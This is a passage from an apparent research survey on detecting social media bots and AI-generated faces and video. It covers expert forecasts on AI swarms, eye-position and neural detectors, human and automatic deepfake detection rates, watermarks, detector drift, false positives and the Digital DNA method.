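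Other experts share some of these doubts. *AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a study in which 63 experts proposed threats and countermeasures, and 47 of them rated the results. They considered 29 of 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but least likely. They expected swarms to erode the information environment rather than decide elections. These are forecasts too, and the experts may share a mistaken assumption.

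It is unclear whether such swarms already exist. In September 2026, Edelson's Hebrew article for Ynet, *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous*, relayed a *New York Times* report that Iran and China were running fully autonomous AI campaigns and that a Tel Aviv company had used AI agents to control 1,000 accounts that joined discussions of elections. Neither case is necessarily a swarm as the *Science* article uses the term, because accounts can post without supervision and still not adapt or remember anything.

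The *Science* article recommends that platforms continuously monitor for unusual coordination, test their detectors on simulated swarms and strengthen proof of identity. It acknowledges that operators could train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. An operator can vary the accounts' wording and timing much more easily than their shared goal, but genuine supporters of a cause also share a goal. Proof of identity avoids this problem, but many people lack identification and dissidents may need anonymity. Gollwitzer's experts rated proof of personhood among the most effective countermeasures but among the less feasible, for political more than technical reasons. They rated none of the 39 countermeasures as both effective and feasible.

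## Generated faces, images and video

If an account uses a stolen profile photograph, as the Rome accounts did, a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web, may find the real owner under another name. This doesn't work for a generated face because there is no original to find. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, think this is probably why operators began using generated faces. In February 2019 a website opened that shows a new generated face each time the page reloads. Late that year Facebook removed a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups that used generated profile pictures and had spent over $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald Trump.

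### Eyes in the same place

The website runs StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network generates faces and another classifies images as generated or real, and training them against each other improves both. StyleGAN's training photographs all had the eyes at the same two points in the frame, so the faces it generates do too. This is hard to notice in a single picture, but several side by side look oddly uniform.

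Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, used this to estimate how many Twitter accounts had GAN faces. Their software finds the eyes in a profile picture and gives each a position between 0 and 1 across and down the image. It then calculates

*G* = (*d*ₗ + *d*ᵣ) / (2√2)

where *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ are the distances of the left and right eyes from their average positions in 10,000 known GAN faces. No two points in the image can be more than √2 apart, so *G* lies between 0 and 1. A picture with no face, or with several, gets 1. The team treated anything below 0.02 as a candidate, which in a picture 400 pixels wide lets each eye be about 11 pixels out of place.

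This threshold caught 99.4% of the 1,420 fake accounts with GAN faces that the team had already collected. It also picked out 1,181 of the 254,275 accounts that tweeted on 1 June 2023, and two of the researchers inspected these by hand. Both considered 54 highly likely to be generated and 113 at least likely, which gives a prevalence of 0.021% to 0.044%, or roughly 8,500 to 17,900 accounts on a typical day. So at least nine in ten of the candidates were probably real photographs in which the eyes happened to be where GAN faces have them.

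Ricker and colleagues trained a neural network on faces from the website and on real photographs. Ready-made detectors had failed on pictures that Twitter had compressed, so the team uploaded its training pictures to Twitter and downloaded them again. The network identified 7,723 of 14,989,385 profile pictures from March 2023 as generated, or 0.052%. The two estimates are close, but the studies overlap. Both looked mainly for StyleGAN faces, and Ricker's team checked its network on the 1,420 accounts that Yang's team had collected, 1,066 of which belonged to a single group.

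Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with generated faces, compared with 5% of a random sample of the others. Operators had created many of the accounts with generated faces in bulk. In one cluster of 1,579 accounts, all but three dated from the same five days in February 2023, and 95% had exactly 106 followers. A face that defeats reverse image search doesn't hide that kind of pattern. Neither team compared these accounts with similar fake accounts that use stolen photographs, so their results don't show whether generated faces help accounts evade detection at all.

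The eye method no longer works well. Cropping, stretching or tilting a picture moves the eyes. More importantly, most image generators are now diffusion models, which remove random noise step by step to produce a picture matching the user's description, and can put a face anywhere in it. Yang and colleagues called their estimate a lower bound even in 2023, and it is of very little use for 2026.

### How well people recognise generated portraits

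Recent experiments on how well people recognise AI-generated portraits have produced very different results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each and asked whether each was real or AI-generated; the average score was 85%. Accuracy fell with age, by 0.6 percentage points a year among phone users and 0.2 among computer users. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a similar test with 165 people, who averaged 54%.

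The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Pavão picked 120 difficult cases, including carefully selected output from the image generator Midjourney. Kim and Kim drew on 70 photographs and 140 generated portraits, so if each person saw them in that proportion, someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 67%. Pavão's result may better reflect what a careful operator can achieve, since an operator can generate many faces and keep the best one.

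Knowing the person doesn't seem to help people spot a generated face. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of familiar faces from photographs. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills were better than 381 others at spotting GAN faces. A dataset creator could select annotators for this skill, though GAN faces are no longer the main problem.

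### How well people recognise generated video

Three recent studies tested people on video. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of historical, cinematic and natural scenes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed an estimated 118 people silent five-second clips of one person speaking. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 reviewers judged clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies.

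| Study | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 24% |
| Liang and colleagues | 60% | 23% |

All three groups did better than guessing, since someone guessing would label real clips as generated just as often as generated ones. The subtitle of the DF26 study, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is too strong as a summary. It is accurate for one generator, LTX 2.3, when it started from a frame of real footage. Viewers called 25% of those clips generated, almost the same share as for real clips, but they correctly identified 77% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0.

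Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study answered "AI" for about 46% of the clips when half were generated. This implies a bias towards judging clips real, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers were biased towards suspecting AI. Viewers showed that suspicion only for certain subjects, such as natural scenery, where they recognised real footage just 48% of the time.

These error rates matter more when generated clips are rare. If 5% of the clips in someone's feed were generated and the person judged as well as the viewers in the DF26 study, only about 10% of the clips they suspected would actually be generated. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used 42 videos, half of them generated, found that people who overestimated their ability to tell real videos from generated ones were also more inclined to share the videos.

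### How automatic detectors work

Some detectors look for a flaw that their designers chose, such as irregular pupils or impossible reflections. Most are neural networks trained on real and generated examples. A frame-based video detector scores individual frames and averages the scores, while a temporal detector also uses changes between frames, since a generated face may flicker or move unnaturally. More recently, researchers have asked multimodal models (language models that also accept images or video) whether a clip is real.

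All three approaches can learn shortcuts. Liang and colleagues tested Skyra, a multimodal model trained to detect generated video, on generated clips that had fooled five reviewers and on their real counterparts. Its balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when they replaced each frame's timestamp with a frame number, so the model had apparently relied heavily on the timing information.

Older training data are another weakness. Many detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos in which software had swapped or altered a face. They look for the traces this editing leaves around the face, but a video generated entirely from a written description has no edited region.

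### From the laboratory to social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across in 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free site for checking suspicious media, or from posts that X's users had flagged as possibly manipulated. It includes 45 hours of video and 1,975 images, as well as audio, from 88 websites. Seven labellers traced the originals, looked for signs of AI and discarded anything they could not classify. The table gives the AUC of the six video and image detectors before and after further training on 60% of the new material.

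| Detector | Medium | Tests used by its makers | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Before further training, five of the six detectors were close to guessing. Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in AUC at 50% for video, but the figures in their table imply 41%. Part of the fall comes from how the material was selected, since people submit what they find hard to judge. The collection would also miss fakes that nobody suspected, which would make the fall look smaller.

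Commercial tools did better. The best was 78% accurate on video and 82% on images. It caught 71% of the fake images, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. About 60% of the images it judged were fake. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would mean that about 40% of the images it flagged were fake.

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, have since reached 81% on the benchmark's images by tuning UFD's approach more carefully. UFD scored 63% in the original study, where it had learned to label every image fake. The improvement is real, but it was measured on fakes from 2024.

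*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a similar result on Chameleon, a set of generated images from online communities that had deceived people. Leading detectors do little better than guessing on it. To test detectors on newer generators, Shykula's and Liang's teams made the clips themselves. These clips lack the variety of real social media, but the teams know each clip's true label, whereas Chandra's labellers had to infer theirs.

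Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Their AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.94 on an established benchmark of altered faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on clips from seven recent video generators. One temporal detector had an AUC of 0.93 on clips from Wan 2.2 but 0.27 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, so it usually rated Veo's clips as more real than real ones.

The researchers then retrained the best detector on 71 real clips and their counterparts from a single generator. Retraining with HunyuanVideo clips raised the detector's AUC on Veo 3.1 from 0.77 to 0.96, although it had never been trained on Veo clips. Retraining with LTX 2.3 clips lowered it to 0.73. A platform would have no obvious way to know in advance which generator's clips make better training data.

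People and software also fail on different clips. The LTX clips that viewers could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors, which scored AUCs of about 0.8 on them. A reviewer who overrules the software because a clip looks real could therefore make the result worse.

Uploading makes detection harder still. Liang and colleagues re-encoded clips, halved their resolution, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a badge like a news channel's. Multimodal detectors trained for the task caught an average of 46% of the generated clips before these changes and 1.4% after. Re-encoding alone lowered the figure to 30%, and adding the badge as well lowered it to 14%, though the scene was unchanged. This was a simulation, and real platforms may process video more gently, but few clips on social media remain as the generator produced them.

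### Evading detection and persuading viewers

Generated video might help an operator in two separate ways, by keeping accounts from being recognised as fake or by making their message more convincing. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that benchmarks provide little evidence about whether detecting a deepfake prevents deception. Similarly, a video that no detector catches may not convince anyone.

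The largest recent case built around generated video is a network that the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, exposed in November 2026. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts used deepfakes of real influencers, some of them Canadian, to push divisive messages about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The operators, who were almost certainly outside North America, altered the influencers' lips and added AI voices to make them appear to read scripts, many of which were also written by AI. From 7 August the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which had 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 each.

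The faces may have helped the accounts pass as real Canadians. When viewers in the DF26 study judged clips from older collections, they identified 45% of those made with LatentSync, a program that redraws lips, as fake. But a borrowed face has the same weakness as a stolen photograph, because the influencer and their followers can recognise it. The videos reached people while the accounts were running, but the view counts are not evidence that the deepfakes kept the accounts up longer or changed any viewer's mind about the trade war.

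The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, which it named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", relied on invented people. An invented journalist who offers an article has to convince an editor, who has no bot detector to help. OpenAI can see the requests made to its models, so it doesn't have to notice a flaw in an invented person's picture or biography.

The Chinese campaign against data centres that OpenAI reported in June used generated images to convey its message, which doesn't make an account look like a real person's. DiResta writes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether they change public opinion. It is also unclear whether generated media helps accounts evade detection, because none of these cases includes a comparison with similar accounts that didn't use it.

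### Watermarks and provenance marks

A platform can look for a mark that the maker of a picture or video added on purpose, instead of looking for flaws. One kind is a signed record attached to the file that lists the device or program that produced it and any edits. Content Credentials is the best-known format. The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but it doesn't show that the scene is genuine, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen.

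The other kind is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels. Sarfraz and colleagues note that Google's Veo 3, for example, adds one called SynthID. Finding SynthID in a clip is strong evidence that Google's tools generated or edited it but, like the platforms' AI labels, doesn't show whether a program runs the account.

A mark can confirm only what its issuer checked. Yang and colleagues' collection included 55 fake accounts with a blue checkmark, which Twitter once gave to accounts it had verified but by then sold to anyone who paid.

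A missing mark proves much less than a mark that is present. If a platform discards a file's attached records when it processes an upload, a signed photograph looks the same as an unsigned one. A watermark can survive this but may not survive compression and resizing. Liang and colleagues recommend testing watermarks against the kind of processing that defeated the detectors. Some clips never had a mark, because operators of open models can leave the watermark out, as they can with generated text. Three of the seven generators in the DF26 study are open models.

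Suppose a share *p* of clips are generated, and a share *m* of those still carry a readable mark when someone sees them. If real clips never carry one, the chance that an unmarked clip is generated is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*)

If 10% of clips are generated and 30% of those are still marked, an unmarked clip has a 7.2% chance of being generated, not much lower than the 10% chance before checking for a mark. If 90% of generated clips were still marked, the chance would be 1.1%.

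The average marking rate for generated clips doesn't show who leaves the marks out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are generated, 90 by people with no reason to hide it and 10 by an operator whose generator doesn't mark its output. If the platform labels the 90, the operator's 10 appear unlabelled among 900 real clips, and viewers who have learned to rely on the labels may trust those 10 more than if nothing were labelled.

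## How accuracy falls after a detector is released

A detector can become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the accounts it classifies change. During training, it learns to estimate P(bot | *x*), the probability that an account with features *x* is a bot. After release, four kinds of change can make these estimates wrong or impossible to calculate, and retraining corrects some of these problems better than others.

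New kinds of account may appear, which changes the distribution of account features, P(*x*), while the probability that an account with given features is a bot, P(bot | *x*), stays the same. Suppose researchers train a detector on accounts that tweet every day, then apply it to a political party's followers, many of whom have tweeted only once. Accounts with one tweet are as likely to be human as before, but the detector saw few of them in training, so its predictions for them are unreliable. Retraining fixes this if somebody labels examples of the new kind.

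Accounts of a familiar kind may also start to behave differently. P(*x* | bot) or P(*x* | human) changes, so P(bot | *x*) changes too. Katyal's dataset dates from 2017 and 2018, when 46% of its humans and 1% of its bots had Twitter's verified badge, so fewer than 2% of the accounts with a badge were bots. Twitter began selling verification in late 2022. If 10% of each group had a badge instead, 43% of the accounts with one would be bots, the same share as in the whole dataset. A classifier trained on the old data would still treat the badge as strong evidence that an account is human. Retraining with new labels would correct this, but the classifier would then have to rely on other features. If operators made their bots match humans on every feature, no training data would help.

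A change in prevalence alters only P(bot), the share of accounts that are bots, as when an operator adds 10,000 bots just like the 10,000 already running. The detector still catches the same share of bots and wrongly flags the same share of humans, so it doesn't need retraining. Its probabilities need correcting for the new prevalence with Bayes' rule, but that prevalence is often what the researcher is trying to estimate.

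Finally, a feature may become impossible to collect. If a detector used features *a* and *b* and only *a* is still available, a retrained detector can at best estimate P(bot | *a*), which can't be more accurate on average than P(bot | *a*, *b*). In Katyal's dataset, a random forest that used both account history and text had an AUC of 0.981. Losing the text would lower it to 0.977, but losing the history would lower it to 0.830.

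These changes often happen together. A wave of bots that use a language model may bring new topics, new behaviour and a higher prevalence, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show what needs fixing.

### Precision when bots are rare

If *p* is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The table applies this to 10,000 accounts and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of humans.

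| Share of bots | Recall | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 90% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 5% | 40% | 200 | 475 | 30% |

The first two rows describe the same detector, and the third shows what happens if bots then learn to evade it. To reach 95% precision where 5% of accounts are bots, the detector in the second row would have to cut the share of humans it wrongly flags to about 0.25%, a twentieth of its current rate.

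In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) did a similar calculation with real scores from version 3 of Botometer. The AUC across all their accounts was 0.85. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and counted every account that scored above 0.76 as a bot, as Keller and Klinger had done in their study of German parties. Precision was 59% and recall 20%. For members of the German parliament mixed with bots that mostly tweeted in English, precision was 24% and recall 10%.

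These figures imply false positive rates of about 2.5% overall and 5.6% for the German politicians. If only 5% of accounts were bots, the same detector's overall precision would be 30%. The test put Botometer at a disadvantage in one respect, because many of the bots were openly declared bots from Botwiki, a kind that Botometer's developers added to the training data only in version 4.

### A fall in bots that never happened

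Researchers who want to know the prevalence of bots can't simply report the share of accounts that a detector flags, because that share includes humans and leaves out the bots it missed. The flagged share is *q* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and solving for *p* gives the usual correction:

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

If 5% of accounts are bots, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 9.25% of accounts, and correcting for those error rates gives the true figure of 5%. If evasion then cuts recall to 40% while the number of bots stays the same, the detector flags 6.75%. Researchers who still use the recall measured before release will estimate that (0.0675 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2.1%, of accounts are bots, and report that more than half of the bots have gone.

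The error can also hide growth in the share of bots. With a true recall of 40%, the share could rise from 5% to 12% while the estimate stayed at 5%. Changes in human behaviour also distort the estimate. If more people schedule their posts and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 7%, the researchers would report 7.2% bots when the true share was still 5%.

The correction fails when recall is close to the false positive rate. Keller and Klinger reported that bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of the German parties' followers. With the error rates implied by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German test, the corrected share rises from about a third to 98%, which is absurd. Those rates may not apply to party followers, who aren't members of parliament, but a researcher would need the right rates to interpret either number.

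*Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of detectors for code written by AI agents, also warns that estimated activity can rise or fall while real activity stays level. The remedy is to measure *R* and *F* again at each date, using a new random sample of labelled accounts. The sample must include accounts the detector didn't flag, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal a fall in recall.

### Scores that change from day to day

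An account's score can also change even if the detector and the type of account stay the same. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested Botometer's scores for the same accounts every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019. The table shows how many accounts had scores on both sides of a threshold. The second threshold applies to the Complete Automation Probability, Botometer's estimate of the chance that an account is a bot.

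| Group | Accounts | Crossed 0.76 on the bot score | Crossed 0.25 on the automation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared bots, mostly from Botwiki | 928 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German-language bots | 27 | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots labelled by Varol's team | 699 | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| Members of the German parliament | 516 | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans labelled by Varol's team | 1,462 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Members of the US Congress | 502 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

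Counting every account whose classification changed at least once in three months overstates the difference between any two days. The total number of flagged accounts may also have varied less than the set of accounts flagged. But a study that scores each account only once can't identify which classifications would have changed a week later, so another team may be unable to reproduce its list of flagged accounts.

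An account's Botometer score changed over time mainly because Botometer judged the account by its latest 200 tweets and by tweets that mentioned it. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues show how one account's score fluctuated from September 2020 to November 2021. The account posted about 16 tweets a week, so new tweets would have completely replaced its latest 200 about every three months. They advise researchers to score accounts as soon as they collect the data, and warn that scores from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable.

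Detectors also disagree with each other. Cresci and colleagues cite warnings that different detectors classify accounts inconsistently, including a 2021 comparison in which Martini and colleagues applied three detection methods to five political discussions. La Gatta and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their five-day experiment with bots trained to evade detection. The detector BotBuster and the language model Llama had a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, which indicates little agreement beyond chance. The detector RFS and the language model Mistral agreed on 95% of accounts, but only because both called nearly every account a bot.

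Cresci and colleagues suggest confirming results by using several models and by running the same model more than once. Repeated runs reveal unstable scores, but agreement between models is weaker evidence if they were trained on the same old datasets, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

### Testing old detectors on new accounts

Researchers can measure how accuracy changes over time by training a detector on accounts collected up to a certain date, then testing it without retraining on accounts sampled and labelled in the same way each month afterwards. *Agent or Human?* used roughly this design for AI-written code. The detector's accuracy fell and then recovered in later months without retraining, which suggests that accuracy depended on each month's code and not only on how long ago the detector was trained.

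Detectors in other fields have declined more steadily. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors of the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. Detectors trained on data up to 2023 had fairly low error rates at first but deteriorated quickly when tested on data from one or two years later. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, F1 fell by 24% to 30% over four successive test periods. Retrained models had an F1 6% to 10% higher than the original model but still declined. The steepest drop came when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%, so lower prevalence probably explains a little of that drop.

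For social bots, the closest equivalent is the 2026 test by Qiao and colleagues, in which established detectors trained on older datasets did badly on at least one of two newer ones. But the newer datasets also differ in how researchers found the accounts and in what the bots were for, so it's unclear from the test how much of the loss is due to time. Qiao's team found that posts in the more recent datasets were more emotional, more often negative, and more often about cryptocurrency and politics. The newest accounts in the test date from 2023.

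La Gatta and colleagues tested detectors against newer bots on an artificial platform. About half the accounts were bots, and detectors trained on older benchmarks classified between 39% and 56% of the accounts correctly. No published study appears to have tested one bot detector over several years on freshly labelled accounts from a real platform.

Few datasets let researchers measure how a detector's accuracy falls over time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks lack usable dates, and that a single snapshot cannot show drift however researchers divide it. It also describes a common error called temporal bias, in which the training data include examples newer than the test examples. Splitting a bot dataset at random can easily cause this, because the detector may train on a campaign's later accounts and then be tested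 on its earlier ones.

The evidence on retraining bot detectors is also thin. La Gatta's team retrained its detectors on each day of the experiment, using accounts found on earlier days. With true labels, F1 was up to 17% higher than without retraining. When the detectors were retrained on their own most confident predictions instead, F1 ranged from 3% higher to 7% lower, because a detector trained on its own mistakes repeats them. The version with true labels used only accounts that the detector had already classified correctly, which left out the misclassified accounts that would have been most useful for training. The 17% therefore probably understates the gain from correct labels.

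### Losing access to the data

Botometer needed to download recent tweets to work. According to Elmas, who studied its logs, the number of checks by ordinary users peaked at 79,621 in January 2023, then declined as Twitter tightened access to its data. Checks fell from about 520 a day in June to zero by early July. Botometer returned in 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores. These are no help with accounts created, sold or hijacked since the scores were calculated.

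The restrictions also prevent researchers from finding out how far Botometer's accuracy would have fallen. Katyal couldn't compare a new classifier with Botometer on an archived dataset, because Botometer's data service needs live tweets, which nobody can now recover for those accounts. A simpler model, BotometerLite, could score accounts from archived tweets because it needed only the profile information included with each tweet. It could also process about 8.6 million accounts a day under Twitter's limits, compared with 43,200 for the full version. A detector that needs less data is easier to keep running, but Yang and colleagues warn that BotometerLite may be less accurate on some types of bot.

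Since 2023, researchers have mostly worked around the lack of new data from X. Qiao's team and Katyal reused old datasets, La Gatta's team built its own platform, and others simulated bots or studied Reddit and Telegram. These methods can all produce useful results, but none shows how common bots are on X today or which detectors still work there.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. One covers public data, such as posts and profiles. The other covers private data and became usable on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers apply through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU. Under the Act, fake and automated use of a platform can contribute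 to such risks, so bot research can qualify.

Private data could help bot detection more than renewed access to tweets would, because login records are much better evidence of who controls an account than anything on its profile. But a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it could easily raise both objections to sharing the records it uses to catch bots.

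Platforms have also resisted sharing public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access that the Act requires. So far, the rules seem to have affected researchers' rights more than the data they have. As of June 2026, Katyal still had no current labelled dataset from X.

### Studies that remove "bots" first

Many researchers use a detector only to remove bots from data they collected to study something else. Suppose a team collects 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are bots, and deletes the ones flagged by the detector in the second row of the precision table. It removes 450 bots and 475 people. If evasion has cut the detector's recall to 40%, the team still removes 475 people but only 200 bots, leaving 300 in the data. The remaining bots are the ones that look most like people, so the team is unlikely to notice them by reading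 through the data.

Wrongly removing people matters more if most of them belong to one group. Suppose 1,900 of the 9,500 people in the sample write 100 posts each and the other 7,600 write five each. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of the heavy posters and 1.25% of the others, it removes 5% of the people but 17% of their posts. A study of what people discuss would then underestimate how much they discuss the subjects that interest heavy posters.

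The choice of threshold can also change a study's conclusion. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list one study that set it at 0.43 and another that set it at 0.76. In a demonstration, Yang and colleagues collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple, but with a threshold of 0.7, their share was largest for Apple. Many accounts that posted about the cryptocurrencies scored about 0.6, while more of those that posted about Apple scored close to 1.

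Yang and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds and comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups of accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against relying on distributions, because they found that these can differ considerably between groups with the same share of bots, and even between groups made up entirely of humans. This objection is convincing when the groups differ in language or activity. Comparing similar groups is safer, especially if researchers also label a random sample from each group by hand. Researchers who only want to remove bots from their data can run the analysis with and without the flagged accounts and report both results.

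### People wrongly flagged

Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an opinion piece by critics of the field, reports that Botometer falsely classified 60 of 515 members of the German parliament, 7 of 68 Nobel laureates and a third of 396 employees of the German news agency dpa as bots. Cresci and colleagues object to tests on public figures because social media teams typically run their accounts, which therefore don't represent ordinary users. But when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected the accounts of all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 in their own test, they found possible automation in only one, whose owner had linked her Facebook account to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts.

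A public bot score can harm people even if no platform acts on it. Yang and colleagues describe some users misusing Botometer by citing it as proof that their opponents were bots. Katyal cites work by Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues showing that detectors may wrongly flag non-English speakers and users of minority dialects more often, and recommends that platforms monitor false positives by group and have people review the results.

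On a large platform, even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people. If 5% of 200 million accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of humans has 83% precision but wrongly flags 1.9 million people. If the platform checks accounts repeatedly and acts the first time a score crosses the threshold, unstable scores increase the number of people wrongly flagged. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, this policy would have wrongly flagged at least 7.4% of the German politicians within three months.

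The harm to a wrongly flagged person depends on how the platform responds. Automatic suspension takes away their account, perhaps along with years of contacts. A test of whether a human is present, like the one X introduced in October 2026, only briefly delays most wrongly flagged people, but the owner of a hybrid account can pass it too.

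## Detection that relies less on hand labels

Detectors can rely less on hand labels by comparing unlabelled accounts with each other, reusing old labels for new kinds of account, or using evidence that only platforms have. Researchers still need some accounts that they know to be genuine or malicious, if only to measure how often a method is right.

### Digital DNA

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* classified 236 detectors and found that 2018 was the first year in which more of the new detectors compared accounts with each other than judged them one at a time.

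"Digital DNA" is a simple example, which Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, tested on the Rome accounts and the Amazon advertisers. It uses only the order in which each account tweets, replies and retweets:

1. A program writes each account's timeline as a string of letters: A for an ordinary tweet, T for a reply and C for a retweet. Twitter supplied at most 3,200 tweets per account, so no string is longer than that.
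2. For every group size *k*, from two accounts up to the whole set, the program finds the longest unbroken run of letters that at least *k* accounts have in common.
3. It plots the length of that run against *k*. The length never rises as *k* grows, because any ten accounts with a run in common include nine with the same run.
4. It finds the steepest drop in the curve and flags the accounts that have the run just before the drop.

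Here are the last 12 actions of four invented accounts:

| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | TAACCACACCAC |
| 2 | ACCACACCTAAT |
| 3 | CATACCACACCA |
| 4 | ATTATAATTCTA |

Accounts 1 and 3 share the nine-letter run ACCACACCA, and accounts 1, 2 and 3 share the eight-letter run ACCACACC. The longest run shared by all four accounts is TA, which has two letters. Because the length drops most steeply between three accounts and four, the program flags accounts 1, 2 and 3.

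Real runs are far longer. In the Rome test, about 980 accounts shared a run of around 400 letters, and in the Amazon test, about 400 accounts shared a run of around 1,750. In the 2017 comparison of detectors, this method caught most of the bots in both groups.

Digital DNA works in any language and needs only an account's timeline. But it ignores what the account posted, when, and whom it retweeted. Two people who do nothing but retweet have identical strings of Cs, even if one retweets posts about football and the other posts about politics. The method also can't detect a bot that acts alone.

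The researchers also used labels to choose the alphabet. They tried a second one that recorded whether each tweet contained a link, hashtag, mention or picture, but kept the first because the second hardly distinguished the Amazon advertisers from genuine accounts. Someone looking for an unknown botnet could not make this comparison.

The test bots also had hand labels. Two postgraduate students labelled them and a doctoral student settled disagreements, according to *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017). Cohen's kappa between the two students was 0.824 for the Rome accounts but only 0.351 for the Amazon advertisers. The gap mostly reflects the different share of bots in each group. If both students marked the same share of accounts as bots as the final labels did (50% for Rome and 89% for Amazon), they agreed on about 91% of the Rome accounts and 88% of the Amazon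 ones.

Digital DNA is much weaker against bots that vary the order of their actions. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) used simulated evolution to produce a group of bots that resembled one another about as much as real users do. The detector caught 21% of them, and its F1 was 0.298, compared with 0.923 on the Amazon advertisers. This is close to a worst case, because the team optimised the bots against the quantity that the detector measures.

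Individually, the simulated bots still looked odd, because they mixed the three actions too evenly. The team measured this with normalised entropy, which for three actions with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃) / ln 3

The normalized entropy of an account's mix of tweets, replies and retweets equals 1 when all three are equally common. An account with 65% tweets, 20% replies and 15% retweets has an entropy of 0.81, close to the genuine accounts' average of 0.8. The simulated bots averaged almost exactly 1. The researchers proposed adding this check to detectors but didn't test a detector that used it, and the next generation of bots could have a more humanlike mix.

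### Networks of similar accounts

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts build a network from what the accounts did in common. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program first connects each account to the items it used, such as links, hashtags or retweeted posts. It then removes the items and connects the accounts directly, more strongly the more items they had in common, to form a latent coordination network. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) points out that follow relationships alone may not be enough, because operators try to hide coordination.

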